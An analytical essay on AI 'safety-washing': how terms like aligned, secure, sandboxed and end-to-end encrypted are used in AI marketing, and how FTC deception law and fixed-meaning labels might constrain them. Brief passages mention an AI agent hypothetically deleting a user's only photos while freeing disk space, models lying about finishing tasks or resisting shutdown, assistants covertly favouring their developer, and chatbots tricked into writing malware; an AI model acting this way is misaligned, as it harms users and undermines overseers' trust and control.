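In early 2025, WhatsApp's assistant, Meta AI, could read a group message only if it mentioned the assistant or directly replied to a message that did. Meta could train on users' questions to the assistant, and users could not opt out. Users saw a notice explaining the assistant's limits only the first time they used it. WhatsApp could truthfully advertise end-to-end encryption between people even though questions to the assistant in the same chat went to Meta.

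No major app meets the strict definition even without AI. For instance, an app may reveal a link to an outsider to show a preview of the linked page. Knodel and colleagues therefore sort apps into five categories, from strict end-to-end encryption down to none. Signal and WhatsApp are one step below the top, in a category that allows small exceptions if users can switch them off. Zoom is lower because its end-to-end encryption is off by default, and Telegram is lower still because users have to turn it on for each chat. An assistant that can read whole conversations is too large an exception for Signal's category, so adding one could push an app down the scale.

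The line between small and large exceptions is the weakest part of the scheme, and the researchers admit that it is ambiguous. A company might argue that an assistant running in well-made secure hardware is a smaller leak than a link preview, because the preview reveals something to an outsider while the assistant reveals nothing to anyone.

They answer that encryption and secure hardware can fail for different reasons. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of scrutiny, while secure hardware relies on a chip's design and on everyone who made, assembled and installed it. Researchers keep finding flaws in such hardware. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, remained unconvinced in September 2026, when it published *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). TEEs are trusted execution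 environments.

The company's reply may be right about the risk in a particular case, but it is a much weaker defence of the wording, because a reader who sees "end-to-end encrypted" has no reason to suspect that the promise also depends on a chip in a data centre. An app could instead say that messages between people are end-to-end encrypted and that the assistant reads them in secure hardware. This wording is barely longer, and both sides could accept it.

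### What ChatGPT and Claude promise their users

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on September 10, covers people with personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI may train its models on their chats unless they opt out. It keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account. OpenAI may also monitor any content on its platforms for fraud, crime and misuse.

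Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic can use their chats to improve Claude and its detection of harmful use. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years. They can change the setting at any time.

The five-year and 30-day figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's 30 days begin only when the user deletes a chat. A chat that is never deleted could stay on its servers for a decade. The defaults may matter more than either number, since many people never change their settings. OpenAI trains on chats unless the user objects, while Anthropic describes its arrangement as opting in.

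Neither set of terms covers companies that build on the models through an API, so a home user learns nothing from a reassuring sentence about "our API". At work, the administrators of a ChatGPT account may also be able to see employees' chats, so an employer could buy a plan because it was "private" and then read what its employees wrote.

OpenAI also lets service providers access personal data on its instructions. That wording is broad enough to cover the contractors who read chats, although few users would realize it. Constantin points out that in 2025 Europe's top court made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users.

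### Aligned with whom?

How an "aligned" assistant behaves depends on whom or what it is aligned with. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write an advertisement that will put off families with children. An assistant aligned with the user writes it. One aligned with the law refuses wherever such advertisements are illegal, as they are in much of the United States. One aligned with its developer might refuse to avoid a scandal or comply to keep a customer, depending on what the developer prefers. Because people disagree about housing, an assistant aligned with society would have to work out what society thinks before it could respond.

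Most requests don't require choosing between the interests of users, developers, lawmakers and the general public. All four want a pancake recipe to produce pancakes, so a test made up of recipes would show excellent alignment with everyone. The word "aligned" is informative only when the test includes cases where these groups want different things.

Advertising can give a company and its users different interests. OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. A user who asks about running shoes wants the best pair, and OpenAI has an interest in keeping its advertisers happy. This doesn't show that ads affect the answers, but a user would learn more from a test of whether they do than from a promise of alignment.

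Formal definitions can leave open whose values count. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety partly as behaviour aligned with "human values" but doesn't specify which humans.

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. A developer might test whether its model lies about having finished a task and whether it resists being switched off, and find almost no problems. Those results are useful and the developer should report them, but if it then calls the model "aligned", buyers may assume that it also checked whether the model flatters users, favours the developer's own products or becomes careless after eight hours of work. To judge that claim, readers need a list of the behaviours the developer tested and some idea of what it left out.

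### An aligned system can still do harm

Even a perfectly aligned system might not be safe. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers have confused safety with system requirements, which engineers normally keep separate. A requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, nature or property, including when it does exactly what its designers intended. Requirements express human values and intentions, among other things, so on this view alignment is a kind of requirement.

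Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that the car doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane would satisfy its passenger but could still cause a crash.

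Khlaaf concludes that treating alignment as safety lets developers avoid finding out what their systems might do to other people. Even developers with good intentions need a risk assessment, because complex systems also fail in ways nobody intended. The assessment has to consider the conditions in which the system will operate.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the same argument about military AI. They fear that borrowed safety terms will persuade officials to approve systems that haven't met the usual standards. They contrast loose claims about AI with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. A protective function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than 0.01% of the time at the highest. A filter that misses 1% of harmful messages would be at the boundary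 between the lowest two levels, but that rate alone wouldn't qualify it for either, because engineers set such targets for a particular hazard in a particular use.

One reply is that alignment researchers also study how to prevent harm. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) list alignment with human values, robustness and bias reduction among the main ways to prevent unintended harm. A designer can also include bystanders' safety in the values a system should follow. If the car's goal is to reach the correct lane without endangering anyone, Khlaaf's safety requirement is part of the car's alignment.

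Three invented cases help test the two positions. An AI agent asked to free up disk space deletes the only copies of the user's family photos. It misunderstood what the user wanted, and better alignment would have prevented the harm. A hiring assistant rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, as the employer asked, and shuts out people who took time off to care for a relative. It is aligned with the employer but harms the applicants. A medical assistant with good values misreads a smudged "1.0" as "10" and recommends ten times the correct dose.

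The photos support the reply, because alignment research addresses some causes of harm, and Khlaaf goes too far in denying that alignment belongs within safety at all. The hiring case supports Khlaaf, unless "aligned" means aligned with everyone the product affects, which a company selling software to employers is unlikely to mean. The medical case also supports Khlaaf, because no choice of values would have helped the assistant read the number.

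Khlaaf's distinction is therefore more useful to a buyer. A product that follows its users' intentions is somewhat more likely to avoid certain accidents, but a buyer still needs evidence about the harm it does. Khlaaf also claims that confusing the terms has let developers neglect safety. This is plausible but harder to establish, because it would require evidence that developers who blur the terms do less safety work than those who don't.

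### Safety and security

Researchers distinguish safety from security in several ways, including the one De and colleagues cite, although the phrase "safe and secure" on a product page may seem redundant.

| Source | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Keeping a system from harming its surroundings | Keeping attackers or outside conditions from harming the system |
| Lin and colleagues | Avoiding unintended harm | Withstanding deliberate attacks |
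| Chang and colleagues | Behaving ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values | Ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorized use, loss of service and tampering |

Lin and colleagues illustrate their version with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob recalculates it to see whether anything has changed. The checksum catches accidental changes, but an enemy could alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate ones. A product can have one kind of protection without the other. For example, a self-driving car might be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack.

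The definitions conflict when a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software. Lin and colleagues treat this as a security problem because somebody attacked the system on purpose. Under Khlaaf's definitions, the trick is a security problem and the harm to the software's victims is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety risk. Chang and colleagues put safety and security in one framework, partly because attackers often combine harmful content with technical attacks.

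Each of these definitions is reasonable, and a company could choose among them after the fact. If criminals tricked its chatbot into writing malicious software every week for a year, it could adopt Lin and colleagues' definitions, count every case as a security failure, and truthfully announce a year without a safety failure.

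## The view that existing law against deception is enough

A company that redefined "safety" after a bad year, so that every failure counted as a security failure, might still violate American consumer law, which goes by how a reasonable buyer would understand the words, regardless of the seller's definition. Most people who read "a year without a safety failure" would be surprised to learn that criminals had used the chatbot to write malicious software every week.

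People who think existing law can deal with safety-washing argue that the law against deception has no list of forbidden words, so legislators don't have to amend it when a new term comes into fashion. It covered "end-to-end encryption" without mentioning encryption, and it can cover "sandboxed" in the same way. It also leaves honest companies alone, because a regulator can stop one seller from lying about its sandbox without imposing a definition on all engineers that would cause problems if the technology changed a year later.

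Officials appointed under both recent presidents have talked this way. Samuel Levine, who headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said in an FTC announcement that AI developers are "not exempt from basic deceptive advertising principles". Levine's successor under President Trump, Chris Mufarrige, said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers, in a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*.

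The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* also argues on free-speech grounds for weighing harms and benefits case by case and restricting advertisers no more than necessary. In its example, early advertisements about the health benefits of breakfast cereal increased sales, competitors copied them, and the public learned more about food. A ban on such claims would have prevented this. But the example works partly because a mistaken claim about cereal would have done little harm, as the Heritage Foundation points out. A mistaken claim about an AI agent with access to a hospital's records could do a great deal of harm, so the same weighing might justify stricter treatment of safety terms.

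### The test for deception

The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. According to the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled or that the seller meant to fool them.

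The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the message a reasonable person would take from the whole ad. A product page could promise "Your chats stay private" above a picture of a bank vault, with a footnote explaining that contractors read some of the chats. The company might be able to defend each sentence separately, but most visitors would think that nobody reads their chats. Under the 1983 policy, accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline.

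Whether an interpretation is reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a page for professional programmers could probably use "sandboxed" in a way that would mislead a home user. Sellers aren't responsible for silly interpretations. In a 1963 decision, the FTC gave the example of someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

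Materiality is rarely hard to prove for safety terms. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, on the theory that companies don't pay to advertise claims that don't matter to consumers. It also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material, even when the advertisement only implies them.

### Substantiation and puffery

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim. The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation (1984) requires a "reasonable basis". The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the product, the cost of getting the evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says its filter keeps swearing out of a children's game needs less evidence than one that says its filter keeps a chatbot from explaining how to make poison. If the advertisement mentions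 a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much.

A company must have evidence for a claim before making it. One that advertises, on a guess, that its guardrails stop 99% of attacks has broken the law even if the figure later proves correct, although the FTC might well decide that the case isn't worth bringing. This rule is especially useful for AI, because outsiders often can't examine the product. A regulator that can't prove a claim false can still ask to see the tests behind it, and can act against a seller that has none.

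Puffery is praise too vague or subjective for a reasonable buyer to rely on, such as "the friendliest chatbot in the world". It is usually lawful and needs no evidence. But context can make praise more than puffery. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" told the FTC that the phrase was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna and made them easier to believe.

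### "Secure", "sandboxed" and "blocks 99% of attacks"

On its own, "secure" is close to puffery, and a slogan like "Secure AI for busy people" may be too vague to be false. Next to a padlock and the words "bank-level encryption", "secure" becomes part of a factual claim, and the antenna decision suggests that the seller couldn't defend it as mere enthusiasm. The law's reach is less certain when a company makes only vague promises, and several states' lawsuits against OpenAI now raise that question.

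"Sandboxed" is more factual, but it can be hard to decide what the word implies. Suppose a company runs an assistant's programs in a strong virtual machine with an open internet connection, and tells ordinary customers on its home page that the assistant is "fully sandboxed". They could reasonably conclude that the assistant can't send their files to a stranger. The company would then need evidence for that interpretation too, and it couldn't have any, because the interpretation is wrong. The same wording might be lawful on a page for programmers, particularly if the network setting appeared beside the claim. For implied claims like this one, the FTC sometimes needs a survey or other outside evidence of what buyers understood.

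"Blocks 99% of attacks" is the easiest of the three to challenge, because an exact number sounds like a test result. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, advises companies to design tests around the specific claim and to get results statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its filter stops more than 99% of attacks needs to test it on at least 299 randomly chosen attacks, and more if any get through. A filter that stops exactly 99% of attacks has a 0.99^*n* chance of stopping *n* in a row, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. A perfect score on 50 attacks is much weaker evidence, because a filter that stops only 95% of attacks would get one about 8% of the time.

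A seller might also be deceiving a bank that faces persistent attackers if it accurately reported how Claude Opus 4.7 did against single attempts but left out the much worse figure for 100 attempts.

### Four federal cases

Four FTC cases involve the claims most similar to the safety terms in AI product copy. All four companies settled, so the facts below are mostly the FTC's allegations.

From at least June 2016, Zoom told customers that it protected meetings with "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), Zoom's servers kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. The encryption also used 128-bit keys, which are easier to crack than 256-bit ones. Zoom had also told customers that it moved recordings to secure storage once a meeting ended, but some stayed unencrypted on its servers for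 up to 60 days.

Zoom had made encryption a selling point. In guidance for other businesses, the FTC pointed out that Zoom had cited its encryption as a reason for healthcare providers to use its service.

Zoom also described a 2018 update for Mac computers as minor bug fixes. The update secretly installed a program that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's Safari browser and stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. The FTC called the release notes deceptive because they left this out. It also called the bypass an unfair practice, a separate charge that doesn't depend on what the company told anyone.

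The settlement banned Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security, and required a security programme with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid nothing, although the FTC warned that each later violation could cost it up to $43,280. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Rohit Chopra objected that small businesses that had relied on the false claims got no refunds, no way out of their contracts and no notice that Zoom had misled them. He also doubted the value of outside assessments, because the FTC had accused Facebook of major violations while an accounting firm was supposedly watching its compliance. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter objected that the order required a security programme but no privacy programme, although people want encryption to keep their conversations private. The majority replied that a better deal would probably have taken a long court fight, and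 that people needed protection during the pandemic.

Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners and had placed them in more than 800 American schools. The FTC said that Evolv had advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive to catch more weapons, its false alarm rate reportedly reached 50%.

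Evolv also boasted of testing by a "fully independent third party". Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, wrote in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that, according to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the tests, worked with the testers to remove negative information from their report, and sponsored lunches at their conferences.

The 2024 settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Ferguson thought the cancellations were at the limit of the FTC's powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC couldn't use its usual route to federal court to recover money for past deception. Ferguson supported the cancellations because they only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part of the settlement.

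IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. On its website, it claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on "millions of faces", and "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variations of those images. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had some tests of the software's defence against photos and videos, but not enough to support its claim that they could not fool it.

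The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes an order that bars IntelliVision for 20 years from claiming that its facial recognition is accurate or unbiased unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept, and the company must keep any results that contradict its claims.

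In a second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), who voted for the case against IntelliVision, worried that it might appear to define bias as unequal error rates. He refused to "fix the meaning of 'bias'", since people disagree about it for philosophical and political reasons. He argued that because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

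This is the best argument that existing law can handle loose safety terms. The FTC had an easier job with Zoom because end-to-end encryption has a commonly accepted definition. "Bias" and "sandboxed" have none, but under Ferguson's reasoning the seller is responsible for the ambiguity. A company that doesn't want to defend five meanings of "sandboxed" can say which one it means. The reasoning comes from one commissioner's statement, but it closely follows the 1983 policy. It may be harder to apply to product copy that makes no claim as bold as "zero" bias.

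Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Most of Workado's customers wanted to check marketing copy and similar writing.

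Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's explanation that Workado hadn't built or trained the model, which had learned from the abstracts of scholarly articles, and had never tested whether it was as accurate on the kind of text its customers submitted. Many companies sell AI products built on somebody else's model and could make the same mistake with a safety score. A developer's test of a general chatbot doesn't show how safe the chatbot will be after another company turns it into a debt adviser.

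Workado now needs competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and it must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement, the kind of notice Chopra had asked for in the Zoom case five years earlier.

### Texas and the hallucinating notes

States have their own laws against deception. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI writes and summarizes patient notes in hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces intended doctors to rely on its products when treating patients.

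The Texas Attorney General found that Pieces's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it looked for severe hallucinations by having a system choose summaries for review, a second AI flag any that seemed to contain one, and a doctor check those. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a poor basis for a rate unless Pieces also knows how many the second AI misses, because the doctor never sees those. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as "severe".

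Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far to trust the product. So a law that doesn't mention AI led to much of what supporters of other approaches want, a definition or an audit, but only for one company.

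### Where the FTC stands in 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its earlier AI investigations and orders and to drop or change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer DiResta (2026) calls the result a "dual approach". The FTC has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

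The clearest sign of the retreat is the case of Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to post fake reviews, and a settlement order barred it from offering a review-writing service. The FTC cancelled the order on December 22, 2025. It concluded that Rytr hadn't broken the law, because the complaint didn't allege that the company had deceived anyone itself or had reason to know that its users would. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the FTC's first action to carry out the plan.

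The reversal has little direct effect on safety-washing, because the charges concerned what people might do with Rytr, not what Rytr had told its customers. But it shows the limits of relying on deception law, since a company with a dangerous product can avoid a deception case by promising very little.

The FTC has continued to bring cases about false claims, filing 13 AI-washing cases between 2024 and late May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, which is encouraging for anyone worried about how AI agents are marketed to companies. But most of the recent cases DiResta describes are about money or abilities rather than safety. Air AI, for example, allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its products.

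One unusual case is almost the reverse of safety-washing. In May 2026 the FTC accused three marketing firms of falsely claiming that their AI tool listened to people's conversations through their devices to target advertisements. The firms had allegedly listened to nobody and resold email lists instead. They had also claimed that consumers had consented to the eavesdropping. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

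Two of the firms also faced a charge of supplying the third with misleading marketing material. The same theory could apply to a model developer that gives its resellers a false security claim to put on their websites.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that bears on the word "aligned". Under the proposal, an AI company could be deceiving its customers if it steers a system's answers towards goals it hasn't disclosed, because people reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy. A wrong answer isn't deceptive in itself. The company can change what people expect by clearly disclosing its other goals, but a line in the terms of service isn't enough. An assistant advertised as "aligned with you" that secretly favoured its developer's products would be an obvious target. The policy might also affect a guardrail that quietly gives users a worse answer instead of openly refusing.

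### Self-regulation and other countries

American advertisers also police one another. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews national advertisements, often after a competitor complains. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but it publishes them and can refer companies to the FTC if they don't cooperate.

In *AI Washing and the Law*, Protzmann describes three NAD reviews of AI advertising. Apple had advertised some AI features as "Available Now" before releasing them. A Google video implied that its Gemini assistant worked more smoothly than it might in practice. Microsoft had based productivity claims on users' perceptions instead of objective measurements. As an NAD attorney, Protzmann naturally thinks well of its work. None of the reviews was about safety, but the same reasoning applies to safety claims. For example, a survey in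 which 90% of customers say they feel secure wouldn't show that a product is secure.

The NAD can be useful when a competitor knows enough to spot a bad claim that a regulator would miss. It is less useful when the whole industry uses a word loosely, since a company that uses "sandboxed" vaguely on its own website has little reason to complain when others do the same. The FTC doesn't have to follow the NAD's decisions, and said in its 1984 policy that approval from such a group won't automatically protect a company. The FTC has also brought a case against TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites.

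Other countries have similar laws, some with stronger penalties. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices ban misleading claims and omissions, and national authorities can demand evidence for factual claims. Those rules protect only consumers, so a company that buys an AI agent has to rely on other laws. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can require a seller to substantiate a claim and ask a court to impose large penalties. Australia's general ban on misleading conduct protects businesses as well as consumers.

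### Late cases that bind one company

Critics of this approach say the cases come too late. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for more than four years when the FTC announced its settlement in November 2020. By then the pandemic had increased Zoom's daily users from 10 million to 300 million, many of whom had presumably never heard that the claim was false. IntelliVision's claims were about six years old when the FTC acted. An AI product can change completely in that time, so the FTC may issue an order after the company has stopped selling the version it made the misleading claims about.

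An order also binds only the company that signed it. After the Zoom settlement, any other video-call company that misused "end-to-end encryption" would still have been breaking the general law against deception, but the FTC would have had to start a new case against it.

The usual reply is that other companies learn from these cases. The FTC has said its food cases form a growing body of precedent that advertisers can use to judge their own claims. The same seems to be happening with AI. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) found nearly identical wording in several settlements, including a ban on falsely claiming that AI will make a product more profitable or effective, and expects the FTC to keep using that wording. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies to follow the wording of new orders and keep records of the tests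 behind their claims.

This shows that lawyers read the orders, and presumably some of their clients listen, but it doesn't show that product pages have become more accurate. Settlements also give clearer guidance on some words than on others. A company can learn from the Zoom case that it mustn't say "end-to-end" if it holds the encryption keys. It will learn much less about "sandboxed", because the nearest case is IntelliVision's, which shows that a company needs evidence for whatever buyers might reasonably think the word means.

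The financial threat to other companies is weaker still. If the FTC rules against a practice in a contested case, it can seek penalties from any company that knows of the ruling and does the same thing. Settlements don't give it that power, and Zoom, IntelliVision and Workado all settled. To recover customers' money after an ordinary first offence, the FTC generally has to win an administrative case and then file a second one in federal court. A company considering an exaggerated safety claim could reasonably expect the worst outcome to be an order to stop.

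Chopra, the sharpest critic of the Zoom settlement, thought the FTC had enough authority but used it too timidly, and wanted it to litigate more, hire more engineers and work more closely with the states. Chopra also proposed turning the lessons of past cases into a formal rule. Companies would have no new duties, but a first violation could lead to penalties and compensation. Such a rule would address the complaint that each order binds only one company. It would do less about the delay, since the FTC would still have to find out that a sandbox was weaker than advertised. Chopra noted that many of the agency's cases had begun with outside experts and the press.

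## The view that the words should have fixed meanings

Chopra's proposed rule would make it riskier to lie about a sandbox, but the FTC would still have to work out what buyers of each product took "sandboxed" to promise, perhaps with a new survey every time. Supporters of fixed meanings would rather define the word once, for every seller, before it misleads anyone.

With fixed definitions, a buyer could compare two product pages without studying either company's security manual. A judge could check a seller's sandbox against the definition instead of relying on expert testimony about what programmers usually mean by the word. A company that closed its network by default would get some credit for the effort, because a careless rival couldn't use the same term.

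Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, make a related argument about legislation on behalf of two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. They complain that people use "AI" for everything from spam filters to companion chatbots, so nobody can tell what a bill about "AI" would do. They want lawmakers to name the particular technology and the harm it does, instead of trying to define "AI" better. Regulators of product labels face a similar choice, and have tried both defining loose words and pushing sellers towards more exact ones.

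### Minimum amounts: "organic" and "gluten-free"

The simplest way to fix a word's meaning is to attach an amount to it. *Product composition*, a US federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires food sold as "organic" to have at least 95% organic ingredients, not counting water and salt, and food sold as "100 percent organic" to have 100%. Food with at least 70% can use the weaker label "made with organic" followed by the ingredients, as in "made with organic oats", if it meets the regulation's other conditions.

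The percentages in organic labels are easier to define than organic production. They measure how much of the food is organic, but defining how a farmer produces an organic oat takes many more pages of rules. Even the non-organic ingredients in a "made with organic" biscuit can't be produced using genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. A minimum for "sandboxed" would need similarly detailed rules, because "95% sandboxed" is meaningless until someone decides what to count.

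"Gluten-free" is closer to a safety term, because a mistake can make someone ill. Gluten is a protein in wheat and some other grains that damages the gut of people with celiac disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, explains in *Gluten and Food Labeling* that companies don't have to use the term, but any food that carries it must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. The same limit applies to "no gluten", "free of gluten" and "without gluten", so a company can't avoid it by using one of those phrases instead.

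Gluten-free bread can therefore contain some gluten. A 50-gram slice just under the limit would contain almost one milligram of gluten. Someone with celiac disease might prefer zero, but still benefits from knowing that the same limit applies to every loaf with that label.

The limit is useful partly because laboratories can check it. The FDA analyses foods with a validated method that can reliably detect 20 parts per million (Federal Register, 2020). Fermentation breaks gluten into pieces that the usual tests can't measure properly, so for foods such as soy sauce the FDA relies on the manufacturer's records of what the food contained before fermentation. A promise not to train a model on customers' chats is similarly hard to check by testing, so a rule about it would have to depend on records too.

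The FDA forecast that its own rule would cost about $7 million a year and bring about $110 million a year in health benefits, according to Federal Register (2013). The rule concerned a single substance and a well-understood disease, so its benefits were much easier to estimate than those of defining an AI term would be.

### A banned word and a tested replacement

Some labels are not accurate for any product. Americans could buy "waterproof" sunscreen until 2012, although the FDA points out that all sunscreens eventually wash off. FDA's *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing* (2011) banned "waterproof", "sweatproof" and "sunblock", calling them "essentially exaggerations of performance" that no seller could substantiate.

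The FDA lets a seller print "Water Resistant (40 minutes)" or "Water Resistant (80 minutes)" on a sunscreen that passes a test, so swimmers can still tell which bottle to buy. An earlier draft had separate tests for "water resistant" and "very water resistant" products. Stating the number of minutes is a clear improvement on "very".

FDA's *Over-the-Counter Monograph M020* (2021), the current version of the rules, describes the test. A tester spreads a measured amount of sunscreen on volunteers' backs and waits at least 15 minutes. For the 40-minute claim, the volunteers spend 20 minutes moving about in a pool, whirlpool or hot tub, rest out of the water for 15 minutes, and go back in for another 20. They dry off without towels. The tester then shines ultraviolet light on patches of skin with and without sunscreen. Between 16 and 24 hours later, someone who did not apply the sunscreen or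 the light checks the skin for redness. The 80-minute test is the same except that the volunteers go into the water four times.

For each volunteer, the tester divides the smallest dose that reddens protected skin by the smallest dose that reddens bare skin. The result is that person's sun protection factor, or SPF. The seller can't simply print the average. It has to subtract a margin for uncertainty and print the largest whole number below

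mean SPF − *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* measures how much their results varied, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table. Suppose ten volunteers have an average SPF of 33 and *s* is 3. For ten people *t* is about 1.83, so the margin is about 1.7 and the label says SPF 31. If their results had varied more, the seller would have had to print a lower number.

A rule modelled on the sunscreen label would change much of AI marketing. A company whose filter stopped all 50 attacks in a test might like to advertise a 100% block rate, but the rule would make it print 94%, roughly the lowest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

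The label must also tell people to reapply a water-resistant sunscreen after 40 or 80 minutes of swimming or sweating, immediately after using a towel, and at least every two hours. If a sunscreen hasn't passed the test, its label must advise swimmers to use one that has. An AI company probably wouldn't voluntarily tell customers with confidential files to buy a different product.

The test uses clean fresh water at 23 to 32°C, and a cold sea with waves and sand might remove the sunscreen sooner. The number is therefore better for comparing two sunscreens than for predicting how long either will stay on during a particular swim. A standard test of AI sandboxes would probably have the same weakness, because real attackers don't have to follow the test procedure.

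The FDA banned only some of the claims it doubted. It thought sellers might be able to prove claims of "instant protection" or longer wear, so it let them submit evidence for individual products. AI claims divide in much the same way. "Unhackable" is like "waterproof" because no amount of testing could prove it, but a company could prove that its product "stops 94% of the attacks in this test".

### Levels of driving automation

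Some properties come in degrees, and a single minimum would hide most of the differences. Since 2014, the engineering association SAE International has published a scale of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and sometimes signals the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within certain limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car could go anywhere a human could drive.

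SAE can't make carmakers use the numbers from its automation scale in their advertisements. Tesla introduced the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, for features that needed constant supervision. Buyers could have learned a great deal from the scale about what those features did, but the names gave them no reason to look it up.

California has given the scale some legal force. Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code prohibits carmakers and dealers from giving a Level 2 feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself. They must also give each buyer a notice describing what the feature can and can't do.

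The law uses SAE's definition of Level 2 to determine which features it covers. It doesn't list forbidden names, and the notice doesn't have to mention the level. A court has to decide whether a name would mislead a reasonable person, which is roughly the test the FTC already applies. That test can be awkward to apply. California State Senate's *SB 1398 Gonzalez Fact Sheet*, which makes the case for the law, says that Level 2 cars perform only functions "similar to autopilot or cruise control", so the law's own sponsor used "autopilot" to mean modest assistance.
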